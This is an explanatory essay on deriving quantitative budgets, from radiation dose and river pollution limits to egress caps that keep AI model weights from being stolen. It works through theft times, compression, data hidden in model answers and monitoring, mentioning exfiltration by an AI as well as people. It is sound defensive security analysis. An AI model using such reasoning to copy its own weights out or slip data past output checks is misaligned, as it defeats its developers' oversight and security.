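# Quantitative budgets for AI data egress and high-risk compute use

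## How an allowance is derived from a limit

A quantitative budget for AI is a cap on something countable, such as the bytes that leave a data centre or the arithmetic used to train a model, together with rules for using it. Whoever sets the budget first fixes a limit, which is the maximum total use over the whole period of concern, and then splits it into allowances. An allowance is the share available to one user, or to all users in one day, month or year. Any recorded use above an allowance counts as an exceedance. The scheme is appealing because the total cannot pass the limit if use in every period stays within its allowance, so nobody has to judge each transfer or computation on its merits.

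That much is arithmetic. Whether harm also stays within bounds is a claim about the world, and it needs separate evidence.

A trained AI model consists of model weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training has adjusted, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running a trained model to get output. Egress is data leaving the computers that hold a model. Most egress is ordinary output going to customers, but stolen weights could travel over the same connections. Unauthorised removal of data, by a person or an AI, is usually called exfiltration. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and is the unit used to count AI computation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64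 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a computation budget applies to that accumulated total.

Now the formula. Let L be the limit, n the number of periods, and m a safety margin, written as the fraction of the limit that the budget-setter holds back. The allowance for each period is

A = (1 − m)L / n

Suppose the limit is 1,200 units over a year and the margin is 10 percent. The monthly allowance is 0.9 × 1,200 / 12 = 90 units. Using the full allowance every month would total 1,080 units, 120 below the limit. If one month used 210 units and the other eleven used 90 each, the total would still only reach the limit.

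Where several sources draw on the same limit, their allowances for the whole time, a₁ to a_k, have to satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k ≤ (1 − m)L

The shares need not be equal, but someone has to check that their total stays within the limit. If three regulators each consider only one user and grant it 90 units a month, the three users can together consume 3,240 units in a year without any of them exceeding its allowance, even though the limit is 1,200.

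The margin also covers some under-measurement. If the meter misses a fraction e of the true use U, it records only (1 − e)U. Keeping recorded use within (1 − m)L then keeps true use within (1 − m)L / (1 − e), which is no more than L as long as e is no larger than m. A 10 percent margin is therefore enough for a meter that misses up to 10 percent of use. With the same margin and a meter that misses half, true use can reach 1.8 times the limit while recorded use stays within the allowance.

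Regulators have used budgets of this general form for decades, and two cases show how much work is needed before the final step, which is simple division.

### From a yearly dose to the air in a room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect). An air sampler in a workshop measures radioactivity per millilitre of air and cannot measure a worker's dose. The NRC therefore converts the dose limit into a concentration limit in two steps, which it sets out in *Appendix B to Part 20*.

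The first step converts a dose limit into an intake limit. An annual limit on intake (ALI) is the amount of one radionuclide, a particular radioactive form of an element, that would give a standard adult called "Reference Man" a dose of either 5 rem to the whole body, with each organ weighted by its share of the risk, or 50 rem to any single organ, if taken in over a year. The stricter of the two normally applies. Both doses are "committed", which means they include the dose the material will continue to deliver after it enters the body. Swallowing and inhaling have separate ALIs, and those for inhaling also depend on whether the material stays in the lungs for days, weeks or years.

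Intake then becomes a concentration. Reference Man, doing light work, breathes 20,000 ml of air a minute. Over a working year of 2,000 hours that makes

2,000 × 60 × 20,000 = 2.4 × 10^9 ml

and the derived air concentration (DAC) is the ALI divided by this volume. Take a radionuclide with an ALI of 240 microcuries, a number picked here because it divides easily. Its DAC is 240 / (2.4 × 10^9), or 10^−7 microcuries per millilitre. *SSRCR Volume I* (2021), a draft of model regulations for US states, uses the same volume in other units, 1.2 cubic metres an hour for 2,000 hours.

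The 2,000 hours are n in the allowance formula. Each hour in air at the DAC uses 1/2,000 of the annual intake limit, or 0.0025 rem where the 5 rem dose governs. Four hours in air at ten times the DAC use as much as forty hours at the DAC, or 2 percent of the annual limit. These calculations assume that Reference Man adequately represents the worker. Someone doing heavy work breathes faster and reaches the annual limit in fewer hours than calculated.

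Few workers are exposed to only one radionuclide, and some of their dose comes from sources outside the body. The NRC converts each intake into a fraction of its own limit and adds the fractions. This applies the rule for several sources in a form that lets different materials share one budget. For the 50 rem organ limit, the sum for the organ with the highest dose must stay below 1, or below 1 − H/50 if the worker has also received an external dose of H rem. After an external dose of 2 rem, the ceiling is 0.96. A worker who has taken in 0.5 of the limit for one substance and 0.4 of the limit for another is at 0.9, so a further 0.1 from a third substance would exceed the ceiling.

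For air released to the public, the commission divides the worker's concentration by a further 300, at least where the whole-body figure governs. The 300 is the product of a factor of 50 to reduce the 5 rem limit for workers to the 0.1 rem limit for the public, a factor of 3 for differences in breathing rate and hours of exposure, and a factor of 2 to extend figures derived for adults to other ages. In the example, the result is about 3.3 × 10^−10 microcuries per millilitre. Breathing air at a public concentration value for a whole year would produce a dose of 0.05 rem, half the public limit. This is a margin of one half in the formula, and the stated reason for it is the adjustment for age.

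### Sharing out what a river can take

Water law starts from the same idea but has to divide the limit among many sources at once. Under the Clean Water Act, US states must calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for each of their listed polluted waters. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines this as the most of a pollutant that may enter a body of water if the water is to meet its quality standard and go on meeting it. The equation is

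TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

WLA stands for wasteload allocations, which go to sources that need a federal discharge permit, such as sewage works, some storm drains and large livestock operations. LA stands for load allocations, which cover all remaining sources and the natural background. MOS is the margin of safety. Subtracting it from the total leaves TMDL − MOS for the allocations, which equals (1 − m)L, where m is MOS divided by TMDL.

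States usually choose the pollutant, estimate how much of it the water can absorb, estimate how much arrives from every source, calculate the necessary cut, and then share out what remains. In an invented example, a river can absorb 100 kg of phosphorus a day, 140 kg is arriving, and the state sets aside 10 kg as its margin.

| Source | Arriving now (kg a day) | Allocation (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
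| Natural background | 15 | 15 |
| Farmland | 60 | 36 |
| Sewage works A | 40 | 24 |
| Sewage works B | 25 | 15 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 100 |

The state subtracts the 15 kg background load first because no permit can reduce it. That leaves 75 kg for sources that now send 125 kg, so if all cut by the same percentage, each has to cut by 40 percent. The calculation limits the total but doesn't determine how to divide it fairly. The state could instead require larger cuts from the sewage works, where they may be easier to enforce, and smaller cuts from the farms.

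Sources differ slightly on what the margin is for. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* quotes the statute, under which the margin must "take into account any lack of knowledge". EPA connects it to uncertainty about whether cutting the pollutant will bring the water up to standard. In its *Overview of TMDLs*, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency describes it as covering uncertainty in the estimates of the loads themselves. A margin just big enough for one of these errors will not cover both. Minnesota also adds a fourth term, a reserve capacity for future growth. Without a reserve, room for a new factory has to come from somebody else's share or from the margin, and once newcomers have used up the margin, it no longer protects against error.

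The river's 100 kg limit renews each day, and the worker's 5 rem limit renews each year. Limits on copying a file never renew, because someone who copies it in pieces keeps every piece. For limits like this, n has to cover the whole time over which the total matters, and the longer that time is, the smaller each allowance becomes.

### How harm rises with the amount

A limit on an amount prevents harm only to the extent that the amount is related to the harm. Toxicologists and radiation scientists call that connection a dose-response relation. Three shapes of this relation matter for budgets.

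When harm is proportional to the amount x, it equals kx for some constant k, and a limit L caps it at kL. This is the easiest case for a budget because only the total counts, so the budget-setter can divide it among days or users in any way without changing the harm. Regulators treat cancer from radiation this way. In a rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC uses a coefficient of 5 × 10^−4 fatal cancers per rem, which it describes as widely accepted and probably conservative. A person who receives 0.01 rem a year for 70 years accumulates 0.7 rem and an added risk of 3.5 × 10^−4. Multiplying the annual dose by two and a half, to 0.025 rem, multiplies the added risk by the same factor, to about 8.7 × 10^−4.

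Harm can also begin only above a threshold. The standard example has long been radiation damage to tissue, as distinct from cancer. The regulator finds the threshold, sets the limit some way below it, and can be fairly confident that use within the limit does no harm of that kind. Exceeding the limit is more serious than when harm is proportional to use, because even a modest excess may cause an injury that would not otherwise have occurred. Estimates of the threshold can also turn out to be wrong. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many regulators draw on, puts a nominal threshold for damage to the lens of the eye at 50 rad (a rad measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays and gamma rays one rad corresponds to about one rem). The US limit for the lens is well below that, at 15 rem a year. But NRC acknowledges growing evidence that cataracts may have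 a lower threshold or none, and it proposes to stop listing them as an example of a threshold effect.

In the remaining shape, a single event does the harm, whatever the amount. A password may be only a dozen bytes long, and once it has reached the wrong person, another gigabyte of traffic adds no further harm. A cap on bytes cannot bound such a loss unless the cap is practically zero, so protection has to come from preventing the event. Much of the difficulty with AI budgets comes from harms of this shape.

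On the commission's assumptions, the severity of a cancer does not depend on the dose that caused it, but the probability of cancer is proportional to the dose. Expected harm over a large population is therefore proportional to the dose too, so a dose budget works. With the password, neither the severity nor the probability of harm need depend on the number of bytes sent out.

Proportionality at low doses is itself a contested regulatory assumption. Few dispute that high doses cause cancer, but at low doses researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background", as David Brenner of Columbia University put it in WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). An executive order of May 2025 told NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down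 to zero. Two months later, Idaho National Laboratory argued in a report that studies had consistently failed to show significant effects below 10 rem at low dose rates, according to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025). NRC decided to keep the linear model. It found no alternative with scientific consensus behind it, and it cites a 2020 analysis that puts any threshold no higher than 1 rem. It does propose to drop the separate duty to push doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" below the limits, a change that could take effect early in 2027.

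The dispute matters less for a budget than it might seem, because the bound only requires the assumed line to lie on or above the true curve. If small doses do less harm than the line implies, or none, the budget is stricter than necessary, but harm still stays within the bound. The dangerous mistake would be to assume a line below the true curve, because harm could then exceed the bound.

### The conditions for a bound

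The whole argument fits on one line. Write uᵢ for what source i actually uses, aᵢ for its allowance, U for total use and f(x) for the harm that an amount x does, where more never does less harm. If every source keeps to its allowance, then

U = Σuᵢ ≤ Σaᵢ ≤ (1 − m)L ≤ L, and so f(U) ≤ f(L)

Three things have to be true for this to hold outside the page, and they are the conditions for a bound:

- **All use is measured.** Nobody can tell whether unmetered use is within an allowance, and it adds to U without appearing in the books.
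- **The link from amount to harm is known**, at least well enough to put a ceiling on f(L).
- **The separate allowances add up to no more than the limit**, after subtracting the margin.

Radiation protection comes close on all three. *Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes sections on keeping records of surveys and individual monitoring, and on establishing the dose a worker has already received, which matters when someone changes employer mid-year. But employers have to monitor only the workers they expect to receive more than 10 percent of the limit, so for everyone else the system relies on that expectation being correct. Doses to the public are mostly calculated rather than measured, for a hypothetical neighbour whose diet and habits expose them to the most radiation. The linear model used to link dose to harm is disputed but probably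 cautious.

The rule on fractions keeps the sum of each worker's intakes within the limit. For the public, NRC currently holds the airborne releases of many licensees to 0.01 rem a year each, out of a total limit of 0.1 rem. Ten such facilities could therefore expose the same neighbour to their full allowances without exceeding the limit. NRC now proposes to raise the allowance to 0.025 rem, which would reduce that number to four. Few people live beside four nuclear facilities, so the higher allowance may well be harmless, but its safety would depend more on where the facilities are and less on how small the allowance is relative to the limit.

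Water law meets the conditions more roughly. The allocations add up by construction. The link between load and water quality comes from calculations that EPA says range from simple mass balances to complex models, and the margin is meant to cover their errors. Measurement and control are good where there is a pipe and a permit, because the permit's discharge limits must be consistent with the source's allocation. Runoff from fields has no pipe, so states estimate it and try to reduce it through a mixture of regulation, grants and voluntary effort. The table above lists the farms' 36 kg in the same column as the sewage works' 24 kg, but the farms' allowance is much harder to measure and enforce.

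A sound calculation may also go unused. The part of the Clean Water Act that requires these budgets lay dormant until lawsuits pushed the states and EPA to act on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, and it has been controversial since, partly because of what it costs the states. The inequality above also assumes that every source keeps to its allowance, which no choice of L, m or n can ensure.

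## Deriving an egress allowance from the size of a model

The weights of a large AI model take up terabytes (1 TB is 10^12 bytes), whereas a short book of 100,000 tokens takes up only about 200 kilobytes at 2 bytes a token. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) uses this difference to propose an egress cap, which is a maximum on the data that may leave a protected site in a given time. If the cables out of a data centre can carry only a limited number of bytes a day, even a thief who has taken over every computer inside can't send out more than that.

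The cap must still allow the traffic the business needs to send its customers. The proposal works best if a model's total output to users over its working life is less data than the model itself.

Greenblatt thought this might be true of a laboratory's best model. A laboratory that expected to run a model on vastly more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training, so he expected a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as much text in use as in training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to get the most capable model out of a given amount of computation, training takes about 20 tokens for each parameter, or weight. Most tokens processed in use are ones the model reads, and those don't have to leave. He concluded that a model might write about as many tokens as it has parameters, or fewer. That conclusion is at the optimistic end of his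 own range, since a model that processes 100 times its training text handles 2,000 tokens for each parameter, and writes 200 of them if a tenth are output. The argument is weaker still for cheap models, which laboratories deliberately keep small and run for huge numbers of customers.

He estimated about a 25 percent chance that a developer could use upload limits to guarantee, fairly cheaply, that nobody could get the weights out without breaching the building's physical security. He gave about 60 percent to a weaker claim, that serious effort to shrink output and restrict uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. These are his guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought, and he says he is not a security expert.

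His worked example was GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4. He took GPT-4's weights as 10^12 bytes and multiplied by ten for each generation, which gives 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB. For the output, he imagined the model writing a short book for every person on earth, 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. If compression brings each token down to 0.1 bit, the total is

8 × 10^14 × 0.1 / 8 = 10^13 bytes

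or a tenth of the weights. Nearly all of this result comes from the compression. At 2 bytes a token, the same books would take up 1.6 × 10^15 bytes, sixteen times the weights, and at 1 bit a token they would exactly equal the weights. Greenblatt called 0.1 bit optimistic. In a small experiment for the same article, Fabien Roger trained one open model to imitate a larger one and used it to compress the larger one's answers. He got below 1 bit a token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

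### The estimate against current traffic

Companies publish token counts, but these combine all their models and mix the text that models read with the text they write. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion a minute on its own API in its third-quarter results. That figure passed 16 billion in early 2026 (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) and had reached nearly 32 billion by October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products by May 2026, seven times as many as a year before (Hindustan Times, *At Google I/O 2026, Sundar Pichai underlines focus on AI agents*, 2026).

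Converting such counts into bytes leaving a building requires several guesses. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed 2 bytes per token, counted half the tokens as output, and assumed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. However, a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, not the 500 GB he gives, and correcting this error raises his estimate of OpenAI's output to about 4 TB a day.

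A commenter on the post used another method to estimate a higher figure, between 1 and 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and Rinberg largely agreed. The commenter started with Google's traffic of about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, assumed that a tenth of it was output and that ten data centres shared it, and then allowed for sixteenfold growth over eight months. Traffic had grown only about threefold by May 2026, by Google's own count. The same method applied to the May figure gives about 21 TB a day overall, or 2 TB per data centre, which is still within the commenter's range.

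If a tenth of Google's API tokens are output, the models it sells by API now generate about 4.6 trillion tokens a day between them. At that rate, they would reach Greenblatt's lifetime estimate for one model, 8 × 10^14 tokens, in under six months. A flagship with a tenth of the traffic would take almost five years, which is longer than most models stay in service. His estimate is therefore reasonable for a top model that few customers use, but much too low for one that carries most of a large company's traffic. His assumption that each generation of model generates ten times more text also looks about right. OpenAI's API traffic rose twentyfold in two years, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, or tenfold about every eighteen months.

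Greenblatt's estimate now looks furthest off on the size of the weights. He projected 100 TB, while warning that he was ignoring the efficiency gains that let developers build a given capability into fewer parameters. The commenter on Rinberg's post cites Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for his company's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which is 1.5 to 3 TB depending on how precisely the company stores each number, and suggests 1 to 10 TB for leading models generally. Greenblatt's figure for heavily compressed output, 10^13 bytes (10 TB), is five times the size of a 2 TB model's weights. For a popular model of that size, a cap alone can't keep lifetime uploads below the size of the weights.

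### The cap for one site

A useful cap may still exist, because a thief can't use all of the outgoing traffic to steal the weights. Suppose the weights take up S bytes as the developer serves them, and a thief can compress them by a factor of c before sending them. The limit is then S/c, the number of bytes the thief has to get out. It works like the threshold for tissue damage, provided that part of a model is of little use without the rest.

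Let B be the cap in bytes a day at one site. The usable share, u, is the fraction of permitted outbound traffic that a thief could turn to carrying stolen data, so the thief gets uB bytes a day from that site, and ukB if k sites hold the same weights and all are compromised. If theft stops mattering after H days, the total by then is ukBH. The budget holds as long as

ukBH < S/c, which means B < S/(c u k H)

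Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that model weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 or more, so a defender cannot assume that no compression will be used (c = 1).

For a 2 TB model at a single site, with c = 16, a thief needs to send out 2,000 / 16 = 125 GB. Over a year, that is 125 / 365, or about 0.34 GB a day. This is the cap if u = 1, which means that every outgoing byte might be stolen data and the bound holds however clever the thief is. If u is 0.5 percent, the cap is 200 times higher, at about 68 GB a day. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

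| Case | Cap if u = 1 (GB a day) | Cap if u = 0.5% (GB a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: S = 2 TB, c = 16, k = 1, H = 365 | 0.34 | 68 |
| No compression of the weights, c = 1 | 5.5 | 1,100 |
| Stronger compression, c = 100 | 0.055 | 11 |
| Ten sites, k = 10 | 0.034 | 6.8 |
| Theft matters for only 30 days, H = 30 | 4.2 | 830 |
| A larger model, S = 10 TB | 1.7 | 340 |

None of these figures includes a safety margin. Holding back 10 percent would lower 0.34 to 0.31 and 68 to 62.

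The usable share, u, has the largest effect and is the hardest to estimate. A thief can hide some data in ordinary-looking answers, so u is never zero. Greenblatt argued that it should be small, because a thief would have to tamper with a large part of all traffic for a long time, and customers would notice if their answers got worse. The 0.5 percent comes from work on inference verification, which checks outgoing answers against what the model should have produced. Without such a check, any gap between the cap and ordinary traffic also adds to u. If the cap is 100 GB a day and customers use 50 GB, a thief can use the other 50 GB without displacing any customer's answers.

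Choosing the horizon H also requires judgement. Rinberg gives two years as an example of how long it might take newer models to make a stolen one unimportant. That makes sense if the concern is a commercial rival. But a model that can help someone cause harm remains dangerous after better models appear, so its H could be much longer.

The formula also implies that a cap can't protect small files. Many firms run a public model with a small private adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises the model for one job. Adapters are often between 10 and 200 megabytes. Rinberg calculates that a 100-megabyte adapter could be stolen in 2.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 GB a day.

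### Public services and laboratory-only models

At Rinberg's figure of 1 TB of text a day, a public service would have to shrink its output 15-fold to fit under a cap of 68 GB, and about 2,900-fold to fit under 0.34 GB. At 10 TB a day, the factors are 150 and 29,000. A large public service could conceivably meet the 68 GB cap, but it could meet the 0.34 GB cap only by giving up most of its customers.

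The situation is very different for an unreleased model, which may also be the one a laboratory most wants to protect. Rinberg collected figures from about 20 colleagues who work on AI safety and found that together their use of models, including coding agents, sent out about 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. A laboratory with 1,000 people working the same way would send out roughly 36 GB a day. That fits under the 68 GB cap without compression, but under the 0.34 GB cap only about 1 percent of it could leave.

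To keep the model's output inside, Greenblatt suggests that approved researchers who use the model heavily work on servers in a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit. The weights would stay in the original data centre, and only finished results would leave the neighbouring one for the outside world. Much research never needs to leave such a network, since a researcher who asks the model to run a thousand experiments may only want a table at the end.

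However, the 20 colleagues may be light users by the standards of a leading laboratory. OpenAI's researchers now use about $600 worth of tokens a day each, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. If a laboratory based its cap on last year's use, its own staff might exceed it.

### What a cap does for detection

Turned around, the formula gives the time a theft would take:

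T = S/(c u k B)

In the discussion under his post, Rinberg sorts thefts into three regimes by how long they take. A fast theft finishes before people can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, long enough for staff to notice and act. A slow one takes so long, perhaps two years, that the model is no longer worth having by the end. He thinks a cap turns fast theft into intermediate theft, which monitoring and response must then stop.

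His own main example shows why the cap is seldom enough by itself. A thief could take a 1 TB model over a connection that carries 1 TB a day in one day without compression, or in an hour and a half with c at 16. The 68 GB cap in the worked example would stretch the theft to a full year, but only if u stays at 0.5 percent. If the checks on outgoing text fail completely and u rises to 1, the thief could take the 125 GB in less than two days.

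A second commenter objected that u = 1 isn't a realistic attack. If a thief took over the whole connection, every customer's request would fail, and surely someone would notice within a day. On this view the danger depends on how much headroom the cap leaves above normal traffic and on how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg agreed that total takeover was unlikely and said the times scale in proportion, so a thief with a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. He values the cap as a backstop because it is so simple. A program to enforce it might need fewer than 200 lines, or the width of the wire might do the job, so engineers can check it in a way they can't check a whole security system. (A real cap also has to let through short bursts of demand, which means enforcing the total over a longer period such as a day.)

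The two views fit together if the budget-setter replaces H with the time staff need to spot an attack and cut the connection. Suppose they need three days when a thief takes over all the egress traffic. For the 2 TB model, the cap is then 125 / 3, or about 42 GB a day with u at 1. This is more than a hundred times looser than the year-long cap of 0.34 GB a day, and it depends on a fast response rather than on any assumption about how well the thief can hide data. A thief who takes a smaller share of the traffic needs 3/u days, which is 30 days at 10 percent and 600 days at half a percent. Staff therefore have to stop a total takeover within three days and a 10 percent diversion within 30 days. Security teams can test whether they meet such targets more easily than they can test a promise that the weights are safe for a year.

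Even a perfect cap would not prevent two dangers that Greenblatt lists. Someone might physically carry the weights out, or someone who controls the computers might use the model where it is, without copying it.

### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

A developer can set a lower cap if customers need less data. The easiest way to send less is to send only what users read. Prompts come from outside, so the developer doesn't need to send them back. Many systems write several drafts of an answer and keep the best. The rejected drafts can stay inside, along with most of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Greenblatt would store all of this at the inner site and have another AI check it for anything suspicious. Later requests sometimes refer back to earlier reasoning, though, which makes it harder to keep track of the data.

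The next step is compression, where language models have an unusual advantage because they assign a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a short code, in which a token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 90 percent takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Uncompressed, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits.

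In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs at the inner site, and both the inner and outer sites have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The outer site sends a user's prompt to the inner site, where the strong model writes an answer. The inner site encodes the answer using the weak model's predictions. The outer site runs its copy of the weak model on the same prompt to decode the answer, then sends it to the user. The inner site has to send almost no data for the parts of the answer that the weak model would have written the same way. Developers could reduce the data further by training the two models to make similar predictions.

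Greenblatt hoped for a hundredfold saving from this. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress real conversations between people and chatbots to 0.18 of their original size. They then trained an adapter for each of ten topics, which lowered the figure to 0.09 with the right adapter and 0.10 when a program chose the adapter from the prompt alone. Gzip, a standard compression program, compressed the conversations to 0.77. The result with adapters is between 1 and 2 bits a token, still more than ten times the 0.1 Greenblatt hoped for. The gap may narrow, because his design requires a model trained to imitate one particular strong model, and Mistral-7B had no such training. Both sites also have to compute exactly the same predictions, and rounding differences between machines can break the decoding.

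These methods all return the answer word for word. Most chatbot users don't need that, since they never see the original and want only a good answer. Rinberg and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three Anthropic models in their study, solve 90 competition maths problems and 257 short programming tasks, then rewrite its solutions as briefly as it could while leaving enough to infer the answer. On the maths problems, compressing the original solutions with Mistral-7B reduced them to 0.073 of their size. Keeping the most compressible of ten solutions gave 0.063, rewriting gave 0.039, and keeping the best of ten rewrites gave 0.034. The rewrites were about four times shorter than the originals, but their compressed size was only about half as large, because the first words to be cut were stock phrases that already compressed to almost nothing.

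Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The tests didn't measure clarity or how well a solution teaches the method, and a terse proof may suit a mathematician better than a student.

In his post, Rinberg converts these savings into the time a thief would need to steal a 1 TB model with 1 TB of daily traffic. He assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights, so the last column of the table divides his figures by 16 to allow for compression.

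| How the service sends its text | Time to steal, weights uncompressed | Time to steal, c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Coded with a shared weak model (chat) | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| With topic adapters added (chat) | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Rewritten, then coded (maths and programming) | 20 days | 30 hours |

The thief's compression roughly cancels out the defender's, so the estimate for a site with these volumes returns to about a day. The site needs monitoring that can react within that time.

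Compression can raise the usable share u, so it may not slow a theft when the cap relies on u being small. Suppose a thief can hide 0.083 bits in each token of an answer, which is 0.5 percent of an uncompressed 16.6-bit token. Tenfold compression reduces the token to 1.66 bits. If the thief can still hide 0.083 bits in it, u rises to 5 percent and the theft takes exactly as long as before. Compression reliably helps the bound with u = 1, but for looser caps the developer has to measure u again on the compressed traffic.

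### Ten yes-or-no answers

The largest saving in the paper comes from a version of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, first tries to solve a problem. It then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether one of the steps is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected site, because the site can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions. On the hardest maths test, a full solution would average about 1,083 tokens, or 18,000 bits, so sending ten bits instead gives a ratio of 0.0006.

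Rinberg and colleagues scored the method on problems that Haiku gets wrong on its own and Opus gets right. With the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

Those numbers should be compared with a control in which Haiku answers its own questions and receives no information from Opus. The team ran this control because reviewing one's own work helps even without outside input.

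| Test | Problems | Solved with Haiku's own answers (%) | Solved with Opus's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
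| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Geometry is the only test with a large difference in Opus's favour. The 72 percent comes from 12 problems, and Haiku reached 67 percent on those by itself. Across all 557 problems, Haiku solved about 118 with Opus's answers and 107 without, or 21 percent against 19. Most of the apparent transfer of knowledge through a ten-bit channel is Haiku checking its own work. The transcripts also support this, because Opus had answered yes to every question in 31 percent of the successful cases.

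The paper interprets the harder tests more favourably, as cases where Haiku lacks the knowledge to correct itself and so benefits more from the stronger model's information. The clearest support is a variant in which Opus also wrote the questions, which raised the programming score to 51.5 percent and the score on the expert questions to 13.1 percent. But a real service would then have to send out Opus's questions too, which would take far more than ten bits. Opus could also refer to the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't do with a customer's problem. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

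Rinberg says the method isn't ready for use. He calculates that if it worked every time, a thief would need 250 days to steal his 1 TB model, or about 16 days with c at 16. Because it often fails, he and his colleagues propose sending a rewritten answer instead, and the full text in coded form if that fails too. Most of the traffic would come from the failures. If ten bits were enough for a fifth of the answers, at a ratio of 0.001, and the rest were sent as rewrites at 0.03, the average ratio would be 0.024, only about a fifth less than if every answer were rewritten.

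## Enforcing an egress cap and checking what leaves

An egress cap limits theft only if it covers every route by which data can leave. The first step is therefore to draw a boundary around the computers that hold the weights and list what crosses it.

### Where the boundary runs

Greenblatt's upload limit applies to a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting the connections between pods of a few chips each, to stop a developer from joining many pods into one large training run. Training across pods means repeatedly exchanging gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight. Ten hours per exchange may be slow enough to deter a developer, but a limit that lets someone copy the weights out in ten hours would still allow a fast theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

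A tight boundary around the weights encloses less software and fewer people. More traffic crosses it, though, because test data and research results that used to move freely around the building now count as egress.

A public service has to send answers to its users, but other outbound flows may be larger. If a tenth of the tokens a model handles are output, a full log of prompts and answers holds ten times as much text as the answers alone, so the operator has to keep the log inside or shrink it before it leaves. Administrators need connections to install software and find faults. Backups, and copies of the weights for other sites, are as large as the model. Someone can also carry data out on a drive.

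The operator can send each of these through the metered link, forbid it, or guard it another way, such as by requiring two people to approve it. Anything the operator forgets is unmeasured use, which violates the first condition for a bound.

### Counting bytes and reading content

Software can enforce a cap by counting bytes and closing the link when the day's allowance runs out. This method is inexpensive and the cap is easy to adjust, but an intruder who controls the machine running the software can also change the cap. The alternative is a link that physically can't carry more than the allowance.

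The 68 GB daily cap from the worked example is an average of 6.3 megabits a second. The strict cap of 0.34 GB a day is an average of about 31 kilobits a second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. A 10-megabit Ethernet link carries at most 108 GB a day, and a 100-megabit link carries at most 1.08 TB.

Real traffic doesn't flow evenly. A laboratory that sends its 68 GB during an eight-hour working day needs a link of 19 megabits a second, which could carry 204 GB a day if a thief used it around the clock. So it makes sense to combine a physical limit on the link's speed, which no intruder can raise over the network, with a counter that holds the daily total to the allowance. If the counter fails, the link still caps the total at three times the allowance. The physical cap needn't be permanent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that operators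 can change this kind of limit fairly easily on links between pods.

A counter is easy to trust because it only has to measure the length of each packet. It does not read the contents, so it works equally well on encrypted data. The operator can also put two counters from different makers on the same link and compare their totals. A flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the other, and any difference between the totals points to a fault or an intrusion.

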